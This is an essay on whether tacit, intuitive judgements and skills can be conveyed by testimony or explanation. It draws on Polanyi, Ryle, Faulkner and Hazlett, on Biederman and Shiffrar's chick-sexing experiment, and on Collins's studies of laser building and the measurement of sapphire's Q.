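# Can tacit and intuitive evidence be conveyed by testimony or explanation?

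## Tacit evidence, testimony and what telling can lose

Tacit evidence is information that influences a person's or machine's judgement but that the person or machine cannot put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse, or a chess player that an attack will fail, before either can say why. Such judgements are often good, but it is hard for other people to decide whether to rely on them. Philosophers have mostly asked whether people can pass on this kind of knowledge in words. Psychologists, lawyers and, more recently, computer scientists have been more concerned with whether the reasons given for a judgement are the ones that produced it.

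The stock example is recognizing a face. A woman at a railway station immediately picks out her brother among several hundred passengers. If a friend asks how she knew him, she may mention his brown hair, his long chin and his walk. But as the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), such a description usually fits millions of other people, and she could tell her brother from all of them at a glance. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses piece together a likeness from slides of 550 facial characteristics, and used the finished composite only as one clue among others.

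Her recognition is an intuition, a judgement made without steps that the person can report. In *Epistemic Intuitions*, Nagel (2007) compares people's quick judgements about who knows what to the way things look. Like appearances, these judgements take no felt effort, can conflict with a theory the person openly holds, and are sometimes wrong.

The woman might tell her friend two things, that the man by the ticket barrier is her brother and which cues her judgement rested on. She can convey the first in a few words, and a friend who trusts her then knows it too. She may be completely unable to convey the second, but that does not weaken the friend's knowledge of who the man is. If a psychologist tested her with altered photographs and discovered that she relies on the spacing of his eyes, the friend could be told this and still could not find the brother in a crowd.

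Testimony is telling someone that something is so, expecting them to believe it on the speaker's word. If the speaker offers only the judgement, or a degree of confidence in it, that is a bare verdict. Stated reasons are what a judge says when asked why, and they can be true without explaining the judgement. A sister may say she recognised her brother by his long chin, and he does have one, but the chin may have played no part in her recognising him. The cause may instead have been sub-personal, meaning something inside her that produced the judgement without being one of her own reasons, such as a flush of familiarity set off by a coat like his. Stated reasons are faithful when they agree with the factors that drove the judgement. An audit uses stated reasons to check whether someone judged properly, so it depends on those reasons being faithful. Sincerity does not guarantee this, because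 people also confabulate, giving honest but false accounts of their own reasons.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Perhaps a good judge can't say what a judgement rests on because there are no unreported facts behind it. Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) attacks what he called the intellectualist doctrine, that a person acts intelligently by first considering a proposition about what to do and then acting on it. A clever chess player could tell a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick, and the opponent could memorise and recite them all yet still play badly. An intellectualist would reply that the opponent never really took the maxims in. But a player also has to think of the right maxim at the right moment, see that it fits the position and see how to apply it. If that required knowing a further maxim, the player would have to think of and apply that one too, and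 so on without end, so no one could ever make a move.

Ryle borrowed a second case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument and understands its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference.

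For Ryle, knowing how to do something is a disposition, a tendency to act or judge in a certain way in certain circumstances, and it shows in performance. This affects how people learn it: "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." He distinguished discipline from drill, which produces blind habits. A recruit who learns to shoot and read maps becomes a judge of his own performance, and learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. Ryle thought one can always in principle state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that the skill comes first and the statement later, mainly for the benefit of novices. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he compared people who use concepts well but cannot state the rules for them to people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw a map of it.

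Intellectualists have since defended their view with some success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys their replies, the simplest of which is Carl Ginet's. Someone leaving a room can turn the knob automatically, acting on the knowledge that turning it opens the door without first considering any proposition. If knowledge of facts can work like that, the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went on to argue that knowing how to swim is just knowing a fact about some way of swimming, namely that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a learner at the poolside can watch a swimmer, be told truly by an instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", and so know the fact while still being unable to swim. Intellectualists answer that the learner knows the fact only by observation, not practically, and critics reply that this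 "practical" knowledge is know-how under another name. Another of the encyclopedia's essays, *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, warns that much of this literature has misunderstood Ryle anyway. We don't need to settle this dispute to see a limit on telling, because both sides agree that hearing the true sentence does not make the learner able to swim. They leave open whether some other use of words could pass on a skill, which is a further dispute.

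### More than one can tell

Polanyi's version of the thought is the slogan that we know more than we can tell. He argued that in any skilled act, a person attends to one thing by relying on others. A blind man exploring with a stick at first feels it jerk against his palm, but with practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the kerb at the stick's far end. He still depends on the sensations in his hand, but he is aware of them only as the feel of the kerb. Polanyi called the thing attended to focal and the things relied on subsidiary, and held that nothing can be both at once. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. A judge can describe what is focal but may have only a vague or mistaken idea of the subsidiary clues.

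He found experimental support in work by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when a shock syllable appeared, yet they picked out the wrong syllables when questioned. The information affected their responses even though their own account of it was mistaken. This result falls short of the slogan because, as Polanyi granted, people could readily observe the syllables once someone had pointed them out. Hefferline and colleagues reported a stronger case, in which a subject learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel.

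Polanyi argued that skills can be taught and still be tacit, because instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by an intelligent effort. For example, someone who explains a word by pointing at a thing relies on the learner to work out what about the thing is meant. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not say.

"Tacit" has at least three meanings, and arguments about tacit knowledge go wrong when people confuse them. In the weakest sense, tacit knowledge is what nobody has yet put into words. Yu's *Tacit Knowledge* describes two such cases from the philosopher Harald Grimen. A pianist relies on background knowledge that she can't describe while performing but could describe later. Similarly, no one can recite everything they know at one sitting, though they could recite any given part. In a stronger sense, knowledge is tacit when the person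 making a judgment can't state the grounds for it but an observer can. Malik's *Tacit Knowing* (2021), following Georg Hans Neuweg, gives the example of a physicist who works out the rules that a cyclist follows without knowing them. In the strongest sense, tacit knowledge is what nobody can state in a form that another person could use. Wittgenstein's examples were the aroma of coffee and the sound of a clarinet.

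Scholars disagree about which of these Polanyi meant. Malik attributes the strongest view to him, while Grimen, according to Yu, doubts that he held it. Polanyi's 1962 paper partly supports both readings. In it, he accepts that motion studies can identify muscular acts the performer could not name, but adds that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together.

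The words "that another person could use" matter here because a statement can contain the right information and still be useless to a hearer. Grimen argues that the gap between a face and its description is logical and does not depend on the amount of detail, since an artist can catch a likeness in a few lines. That shows that words are a poor medium for faces, but not that no statement could capture one. A digital photograph is itself a long list of numbers, though nobody could recognise a man from reading the list. Often a change of medium is enough. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, knows what house wrens look like but cannot say what sets them apart from similar birds; a picture would show the difference. He can say exactly where Traverse City is only by pointing to a spot on his hand, which is shaped like lower Michigan.

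### What a hearer gets by being told

Transmission occurs when a hearer gains a speaker's knowledge or justification by accepting what the speaker says. *What is Transmission?* (Greco, 2015) contrasts two cases. A mother tells her three-year-old that there is milk in the refrigerator, and now he knows it. A used-car salesman tells a customer that a car has never been in an accident, and the customer believes him but does not know it, even if the salesman does. Greco attributes the difference to communities applying a stricter standard to information entering the community than to information already circulating in it. A verdict on tacit grounds will often be new to the community and will then face the stricter standard, with little evidence the speaker can offer to meet it.

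Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, similarly distinguishes two ways of learning from what someone says. A hearer can treat the utterance as evidence, like a thermometer reading or a measles rash, and infer that it is probably true. Or the hearer can simply trust the speaker, in which case the belief rests on the speaker's own grounds. On Faulkner's account, only the trusting hearer receives transmitted knowledge, and only if the speaker can articulate grounds, or direct the hearer to grounds, that would in principle allow someone to know the thing at first hand. A physicist who says that E = mc² meets this condition, even if the hearer could never follow the derivation. So does someone who sees the cat on the mat and says so, but "I can see it" does not let the hearer know it in the way the speaker does, because it does not convey the detail of the experience. Faulkner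 calls this epistemic loss.

Faulkner argues that testimony loses all knowledge of what an experience is like. The standard illustration is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has learned all there is to know about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room, yet seems to learn something more when she first sees a red tomato. The facts that ground such knowledge are visible only from the point of view of the person having the experience. Stating them for someone else means putting them in terms that belong to no one's point of view, and then they are no longer the same facts. Mary can learn from a trustworthy speaker that the tomato is a ripe red, but not what the speaker knows about seeing it. Faulkner extends the argument, more contentiously, to moral and aesthetic knowledge. He allows that a hearer with enough similar experience may still be able to imagine the speaker's point of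 view. Most hearers are better placed to do this than Mary, who has no experience of colour to draw on before she leaves the room.

The woman at the station seems to pass Faulkner's test, but only because the test lets a speaker direct a hearer to her grounds. She cannot articulate them, but she can say "look at him", which would satisfy anyone who has met her brother. A judge whose grounds no one else can look at is in a worse position, because hearers can only treat the verdict like a thermometer reading, relying on it as an indicator without examining the grounds behind it.

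Many philosophers say that telling cannot transmit understanding either. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, traces this view to a widespread intuition that to understand something is to see it for oneself. A man might learn from a reliable source that faulty wiring burned a house down, but have no idea how wiring could start a fire. He would have a true belief about the cause, but could not tell whether the house next door was safe.

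Pessimists argue that understanding requires something telling cannot give, such as intellectual achievement, the feeling of things falling into place, certain abilities, direct acquaintance, or a grasp of structure that no single proposition captures. Hazlett discusses all five arguments and accepts none. He points out that some understanding takes no achievement. For example, a man who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog nibbling a scrap of it understands at once what happened. Hazlett treats the feeling and the abilities as consequences of understanding, not parts of it, so even if words cannot convey them, words may still convey the understanding that produces them. Nor is acquaintance necessary, since people can understand natural selection without it. As for structure, speakers can show things, tell stories and draw analogies as well as assert propositions.

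The argument from abilities bears most on tacit evidence because it concerns what the hearer can do afterwards. Pessimists say that abilities come only from practice. Hazlett answers with the chef Jacques Pépin's test for how well meat is cooked. With the thumb and index finger touching lightly, the muscle at the base of the thumb feels like rare meat when pressed; the middle finger gives medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. A listener can use the test correctly the first time. This is a good counterexample to the pessimists' general claim, but it works because the listener can already feel how firm their hand and the meat are, and the words only tell them what to compare. It is much less clear that such instructions exist for learners who cannot yet perceive the relevant differences.

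Hazlett's own account of testimony also limits the scope of his optimism. He proposes that an attitude is testimonial when the hearer's holding it depends on the speaker's perceived credibility, and when the hearer may refer challengers back to the speaker and blame the speaker for errors. Some explanations do leave a hearer in that position. But a hearer who comes to see the connections for herself need not give them up if she discovers that the teacher was a fraud, so by Hazlett's test her understanding is no longer testimonial. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, calls this kind of teaching propagation, which yields first-hand knowledge, and distinguishes it from transmission, which yields second-hand knowledge. Given this distinction, much of the disagreement is about where testimony stops, and the practical question is whether a given piece of telling transmits knowledge or propagates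 it.

### What can go missing

Testimony can therefore pass on knowledge and still lose part of what the speaker had. Six properties of a judgement can each be kept or lost in the telling, largely independently of the others. The friend who has just heard "that's my brother" is again an example.

- Evidential weight is how far the news ought to shift the hearer's belief. The friend may get nearly all of it.
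- Directness of justification concerns what the belief rests on. The sister's rests on the man's appearance, the friend's on the sister.
- Ability to apply the knowledge to new cases. Tomorrow, on another platform, the sister will recognise him again. The friend may not.
- Ability to notice when it fails. If the man turns round and something about him is wrong, the sister will hesitate; the friend has nothing to hesitate over. Ryle's trained recruit has this ability and a drilled one lacks it.
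- Independence from others' evidence. The friend's belief adds nothing to the sister's, and anyone who counts them as two witnesses has counted one pair of eyes twice.
- Openness to checking, which is whether a third party could examine the grounds and find a fault in them.

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, makes weight and independence exact. Its handiest form uses odds. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

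odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a sign is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the friend knows which train the brother was catching, and gives odds of 1 to 4 that the man at the barrier is him. The sister then says that it is. She says so 90 per cent of the time when the man is her brother, and 3 per cent of the time when he is some other man of her brother's build. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 3 = 30, so the odds become 30 to 4, a probability of about 88 per cent. A second sister, equally good at recognising him, says the same. If she looked for herself, and the two are not prone to the same mistakes, the friend can multiply by 30 again and reach odds of 225 to 1. If she is only repeating what she heard, her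 words are just as likely whether or not the man is the brother, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

The calculation doesn't use any facial details, such as the chin or the spacing of the eyes. A verdict given without reasons can be strong evidence, provided the hearer has some idea of the judge's record. But a hearer who has never seen the judge at work has no obvious way to get the figures of 90 and 3, and that is when people start asking for reasons.

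The judge might also be a machine. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it can answer questions and give reasons for its answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can give the model a disposition that no one has described to it in words. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached the answer, but it may not be faithful.

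## Chick sexing: an expert skill taught by one page of instructions

Chick sexers are a favourite example, among philosophers who study knowledge, of people who judge well but can give no reasons. They work in hatcheries, sorting day-old chicks into males and females at about a thousand an hour, and get about 98% right. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said of a difficult chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

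### Knowledge without reasons

Philosophers use the example in a dispute between internalists and externalists about knowledge. Internalists hold that people who know something must be able to find, on reflection, reasons for believing it. Externalists deny this. Reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, requires only that the belief be true and produced by a reliable process. In Douglas Gasking's 1962 version of the example, a trainee looks at photographs of chicks, guesses the sex of each and hears whether he was right. His guesses eventually become reliable, though he cannot explain them. If he then knows that a chick is male, people can have knowledge without having reasons.

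Internalists reasonably reply that an experienced sexer does have a reason, which is his long record of being right. Externalists therefore changed the example to a trainee who has become reliable but has not yet been tested, so he has no grounds for thinking that he has the skill. In Robert Brandom's version, the sexers also think they go by sight when they in fact go by smell, so "it looks male" is no use as a reason either. Intuitions differ about whether such a person knows the chick's sex. Reliabilists say that he does, internalists say that he does not, and it is hard to see what further detail would settle the disagreement.

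Unlike these imaginary sexers, real ones knew how accurate their verdicts were, and so did the hatcheries, because hatcheries kept careful records and paid sexers by the number of birds they sexed correctly. If a sexer is right about 98 per cent of chicks of either sex, the verdict "male" has a likelihood ratio of 98 ÷ 2 = 49, and a hatchery can act on it without hearing any reasons.

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, noted that people know the sex of a chicken, or the name that goes with a face, from subtle visual cues without knowing what the cues are. He took this as one sign that knowledge does not always need a supporting argument. He proposed that a person knows something when her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that may properly be ignored. Her evidence is the whole of her perceptual experience and memory, and it eliminates any possibility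 in which she would be having a different experience. A sexer looking at a male chick can eliminate the possibility that it is an ordinary female, because an ordinary female would have looked different. She can't eliminate the possibility that it is a freak female that looks exactly like a male, so she knows the chick is male only if she may properly ignore that possibility.

Lewis added that it makes no difference whether words exist for this evidence, or whether the person could find them if they did. On his account, the sexer has plenty of evidence and lacks only a description of it. Someone else might be able to describe it.

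### From a circled region to a rule

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to do that in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. Irving Biederman, a psychologist of visual perception, had come across the problem in a textbook that reproduced pictures of chicks' genitals T. H. Canfield had published in 1941. He studied the pictures on and off for almost two decades without finding what distinguished the males. He and Margaret Shiffrar asked other psychologists who had tried, and all but one admitted they had failed too.

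Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a cockerel's comb appears only about a month after hatching. Farmers had no way to identify males sooner until the late 1920s, when the Japanese discovered a visible difference between the sexes in newly hatched chicks. A Japanese delegation demonstrated the method in Canada in 1934, and schools for sexers opened in Washington state and in Petaluma, California, the same year.

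Heimer Carlson was in the first class at Petaluma. By the time Biederman and Shiffrar read about him in a newspaper, he had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They interviewed him while he sexed several hundred more. A sexer holds the chick in one hand, empties its bowel and presses open the vent to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a bright lamp.

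The researchers gave Carlson a copy of Canfield's pictures and asked him to circle the critical area in each. They then compared the circled beads for themselves and saw that the males' were convex, while the females' were flat or concave. When they showed him their sketch of these shapes, he agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

So an observer put into words what the expert had only pointed to, much as researchers have drawn up lists of indicators from nurses' worry about their patients. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is most of the rule, but a beginner could not tell from those two words which of several lumps and folds they applied to. The philosophers' example of a sexer who can say nothing about the grounds of a judgement is to that extent inaccurate.

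Biederman and Shiffrar also explain why so short a rule could work. People can tell a bulge from a hollow from almost any angle. Length and degree of curvature appear to change with the viewpoint, and people judge them slowly and inaccurately. If the sexes had differed only in how strongly the bead curved, a learner would have needed a new standard of measurement. As with Hazlett's example of testing meat against the muscle of the thumb, the instructions only had to direct an ability the learner already had.

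Soldiers learning to recognise tanks face a similar problem. Biederman and Shiffrar print profiles of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact, which few people could sort by eye. A reader who learns that only the Warsaw Pact turrets are completely rounded at the rear can sort all seven immediately. Not every skill will have a contrast like this, and Biederman and Shiffrar allow that people may have to weigh many cues together when there is none.

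### The test on 18 pictures

To test how much of the skill the rule captured, the researchers recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone judged Canfield's 18 pictures, knowing that half were male, and nobody learned which answers were right. The participants at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading one page of instructions. The instructions were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above them. A male's bead would be round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would be either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The page also had two small drawings for each sex, so the instructions were not only verbal. Participants at Buffalo got no instructions, and both groups judged the pictures again in a new order. Five professional sexers, with an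 average of 24 years in the job, judged the same pictures.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices given the page | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices given nothing | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | none |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The novices probably began a little above that because many took a prominent bead to mean a male, which is right more often than not. Seeing the pictures a second time did not help the Buffalo group, so familiarity cannot explain the other group's gain. The researchers divided the groups by campus rather than at random, which weakens the design, but the two started at nearly the same level, and a difference between campuses is unlikely to account for a rise of more than 23 points.

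The more telling result is that, after instruction, novices tended to misjudge the same pictures as professionals did. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that judged each of the 18 pictures correctly, then correlated the groups' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relation. The correlation between novices and professionals rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after it, which means that the novices' scores could predict 67 per cent of the variation in the professionals' scores, up from 4 per cent. The instructed novices' scores now correlated more closely with the professionals' than with their own from a minute earlier, for which the figure was .63. Among novices who read nothing, the first and second attempts correlated at .87.

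Oddly, the instructed novices also matched the professionals better than the professionals matched one another. When the researchers split the five sexers at random into two groups, the correlation between the groups was only .57. This is probably because there were so few experts that each group's average covered only two or three people and was therefore noisy.

The test put the professionals at a disadvantage, so the table does not show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. On the job, these sexers reported a peak accuracy of 99.4 per cent. Canfield had chosen his pictures to show rare and difficult types, and none of the sexers had seen a picture of a chick's genitals before. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how often its type occurs among ordinary chicks, the professionals' score rose to 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices' to 89.8. They guess that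 the rest of the professionals' shortfall came from working with still images, because with a live chick a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead swell and shrink. The test also left out handling the bird, which takes great dexterity, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched the professionals in a hatchery.

### Whether experts use the rule

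The page clearly conveyed much of what the professionals knew about these pictures, but it may not have described how they judged them. Two people can agree about every chick and still rely on different signs, provided that the signs usually occur together.

The professionals said they looked for the bead but also matched each chick to a "type" they had learned. One reported 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. A sexer who matches types should do better on common types than on rare ones. A novice who applies the rule should too, if the shape of the bead is harder to make out in the rare types, as Biederman and Shiffrar believe. Both groups did score better when the common types counted for more. The correlation of .82 is therefore about what one would expect whether the professionals used the rule or their memory of types.

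One picture does favour the rule. It shows a female whose concave bead lies at an angle that makes it look convex, and all five professionals called it a male. Someone reading the shape of the bead would make this mistake. Still, a single picture is weak evidence, and a sexer who relies on remembered types might have been reminded of a male one. A better test would be to alter only the bead in a picture and see whether the experts changed their verdict, but Biederman and Shiffrar used only the pictures that Canfield had published. They suggest that sexers use the simple contrast for most chicks and fall back on remembered types where it fails. They add that a familiar type might sometimes be quicker to recognise than the shape of its bead.

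The rare types mattered because of how hatcheries paid. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each bird they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer therefore had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything, and at 95 per cent would have lost 80 cents on every hundred birds. The sexers said they had reached 95 per cent within about two and a half months. Reaching their best took 3.3 years on average, at roughly a million birds a year, and they spent much of that time on the rare types. The page of instructions did not shorten this later stage. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types, with the critical features marked, might shorten it, but they did not make one.

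The way the sexers trained suggests that the skill could have been put into words, despite their long apprenticeship. They learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked, and none recalled seeing a simple diagram. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017) likewise describes quick repetition as the core of the training. Horsey, however, says that instructors do point out the diagnostic cues, so practice may have varied between schools. Where instructors did not, some of the years of training may reflect poor teaching.

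### Why the judgement feels like seeing

Horsey denies that the sexer's inability to explain is peculiar, since nobody can say by introspection how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. Chick sexing differs from recognising chairs in that people do not pick it up from ordinary exposure.

Horsey argues that the sexer's judgement is probably built from separate cues, even though it seems to the sexer to come whole. His best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in a word at a glance, but when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing, since "rows" sounds like "rose". This is good evidence that a judgement can feel whole when it isn't, but weaker evidence about chick sexing, because writing comes already divided into letters, unlike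 a chick's vent.

If experts do use cues, we need to explain how telling a beginner about one can help produce a skill that the beginner later can't explain. A birdwatcher who has read that a marsh tit lacks the willow tit's wing patch, by contrast, looks for the patch deliberately and can say so. Horsey answers that people also learn regularities unconsciously, but only among things they attend to. An instruction directs the learner's attention to the right place, and the learner then unconsciously picks up the regularities there through repeated exposure. On this view, a teacher can help someone begin to acquire an expert's skill without knowing which cues the expert uses. Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment fits this idea but doesn't test the effect of practice, since they retested their novices straight after the lesson.

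Sexers could check a verdict without relying on anyone's reasons. They would pass a doubtful chick to their colleagues and, if opinions differed, cut it open to examine its sex organs. They could also hide a possible mistake by calling the chick male, presumably because nobody had a use for it afterwards. Birdwatchers trust identifications based on a bird's overall look, which they call its "jizz", but generally want some objective confirmation. Horsey tells of a distant wading bird whose jizz no one recognised. A crowd gathered to see it, and when it landed near the hide, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

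## Laser building: a skill that written instructions did not pass on

One page of instructions taught novices much of what professional chick sexers could see in a picture of a chick, but physicists who wanted to copy a new laser in the early 1970s could not do it from many pages of written material alone. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the ability to build this laser spread between laboratories.

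The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure gives more power, but an electric current tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc, and a laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it. When Origin announced its laser in early 1970, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

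### What the papers left out

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He could easily tell who had learned the skill, because a laser either worked or did not.

None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had sent someone to work there. Even people who had seen a working laser often failed to build their own and had to go back or telephone.

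Some authors had left out details on purpose. They wrote their early papers mainly to establish that they were first, and a scientist at Origin told Collins that an article never contains enough for someone else to do the work. Hosts were also secretive with visitors, but more politely. They answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little.

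Hosts also left things out because they did not know those things mattered. Collins gives an example in the Physics Today interview *Q&A Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

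Some of what the experts told people was misleading. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found them impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it could have saved six months and £2,000 by asking its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

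One sentence would have been enough to tell a beginner to keep the wire short or not to worry about the exact shape of the electrodes. These examples are therefore much better evidence that experts are bad at judging what a learner needs to hear than that some knowledge cannot be stated, since the builders did not fully understand why their own lasers worked. One told Collins that he had four theories of how his laser worked, and that they contradicted each other.

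Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both failed, although facts can usually be passed on this way. Two failures are not many, but a plausible explanation is that a go-between who can only repeat instructions cannot help when something unexpected goes wrong.

Collins did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. One British laboratory and one French one had been only about six months behind Origin with a more advanced version. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins also acknowledged that he had picked a field that suited his argument. It was new, so few physicists had learned the skills as students, and experimental,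 so their skills showed in visible objects.

### The ringing of sapphire

Physicists took much longer to copy a measurement that Collins described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how long it rings after being struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

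To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches how fast the vibration fades. Any loss of energy, such as friction between the thread and the crystal, makes Q look lower than it is.

In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the Russian crystals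 did not explain the high Q.

The Glasgow team learned several things by watching Checkhov. He spent about half as long as they did pumping out the air, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible, and used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. The Russians had already published advice to put a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal, but they had no way to describe the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

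They said the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure if they got it several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed a result.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulae or diagrams. This is broader than the usual definition, because it includes things that people have merely left unsaid. He divides it into five kinds:

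- Concealed knowledge is what experts keep to themselves or journals have no room for.
- Mismatched salience occurs when two people attend to different features of an experiment. The expert does not realise that the learner needs to be told something, and the learner does not know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not by describing it. How much grease to leave on a thread is an example.
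- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without the expert realising it. A visitor may copy the habit without either of them noticing.
- Uncognised knowledge is like the ability to speak one's own language grammatically. People acquire it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and it may be impossible ever to spell out.

He found no sign that the visits had passed on uncognised knowledge, because the Moscow and Glasgow physicists had similar scientific backgrounds. He thought the advice about the vacuum and the short thread had been concealed or had not seemed worth mentioning.

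Collins later reduced his scheme to three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on a society's sense of what is appropriate in a given context. Most of what the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists learned from visits seems to be relational.

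The visits also gave the Glasgow team a reason to believe the Russian results, which they did before they had seen a high reading. Their leader told Collins that when Checkhov said a change would make the reading worse, it did, so the team could judge him by his record on these small predictions. They stayed confident even after the mistake about the crystal. Mistakes in this experiment usually lower the reading, so their own failures were only weak evidence against the Russian figure.

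If they had not believed it, they would probably have given up. A physicist who had struggled with another kind of laser told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." People can therefore help someone acquire a skill without describing it, by saying that it can be done and how hard it is. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many attempts a result had taken them and how many it still took. Such figures might sometimes have made a visit unnecessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

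### Can someone be told how to do a thing?

The Glasgow physicists learned mostly by watching Checkhov work and trying things for themselves, rather than through testimony. In *Testimony and Knowing How*, Hawley (2010) points out that people learn a great deal from conversation without simply accepting what someone says as true, and asks whether there is a useful notion of testimonial know-how.

Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argues that know-how does not pass easily by testimony. Suppose Bill knows how Barack Obama will govern and tells Hannah. If she understands and trusts him, she now knows it too. But if Bill tells her how to ride a bicycle, she may understand and trust him just as much and still not know how to ride. Poston takes this difference as evidence against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. If that view were right, he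 argues, telling should pass on know-how as easily as it passes on other facts. The philosophers Carter and Pritchard describe a guitarist who tells a friend the finger movements of his signature riff. The friend learns that this is the way to play the riff, but does not learn how to play it.

Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, responds with the example of Sally, a tourist who wants to visit a composer's house. Mark, a passer-by who knows where it is, tells her it is the red house on Bond Street. Sally already knows the way to Bond Street, so she now knows how to find the house. She had to understand Mark and accept what he said, and Peet argues that Mark also had to be reliable. On his account, her new know-how is therefore testimonial, unless it merely follows from a fact Mark told her.

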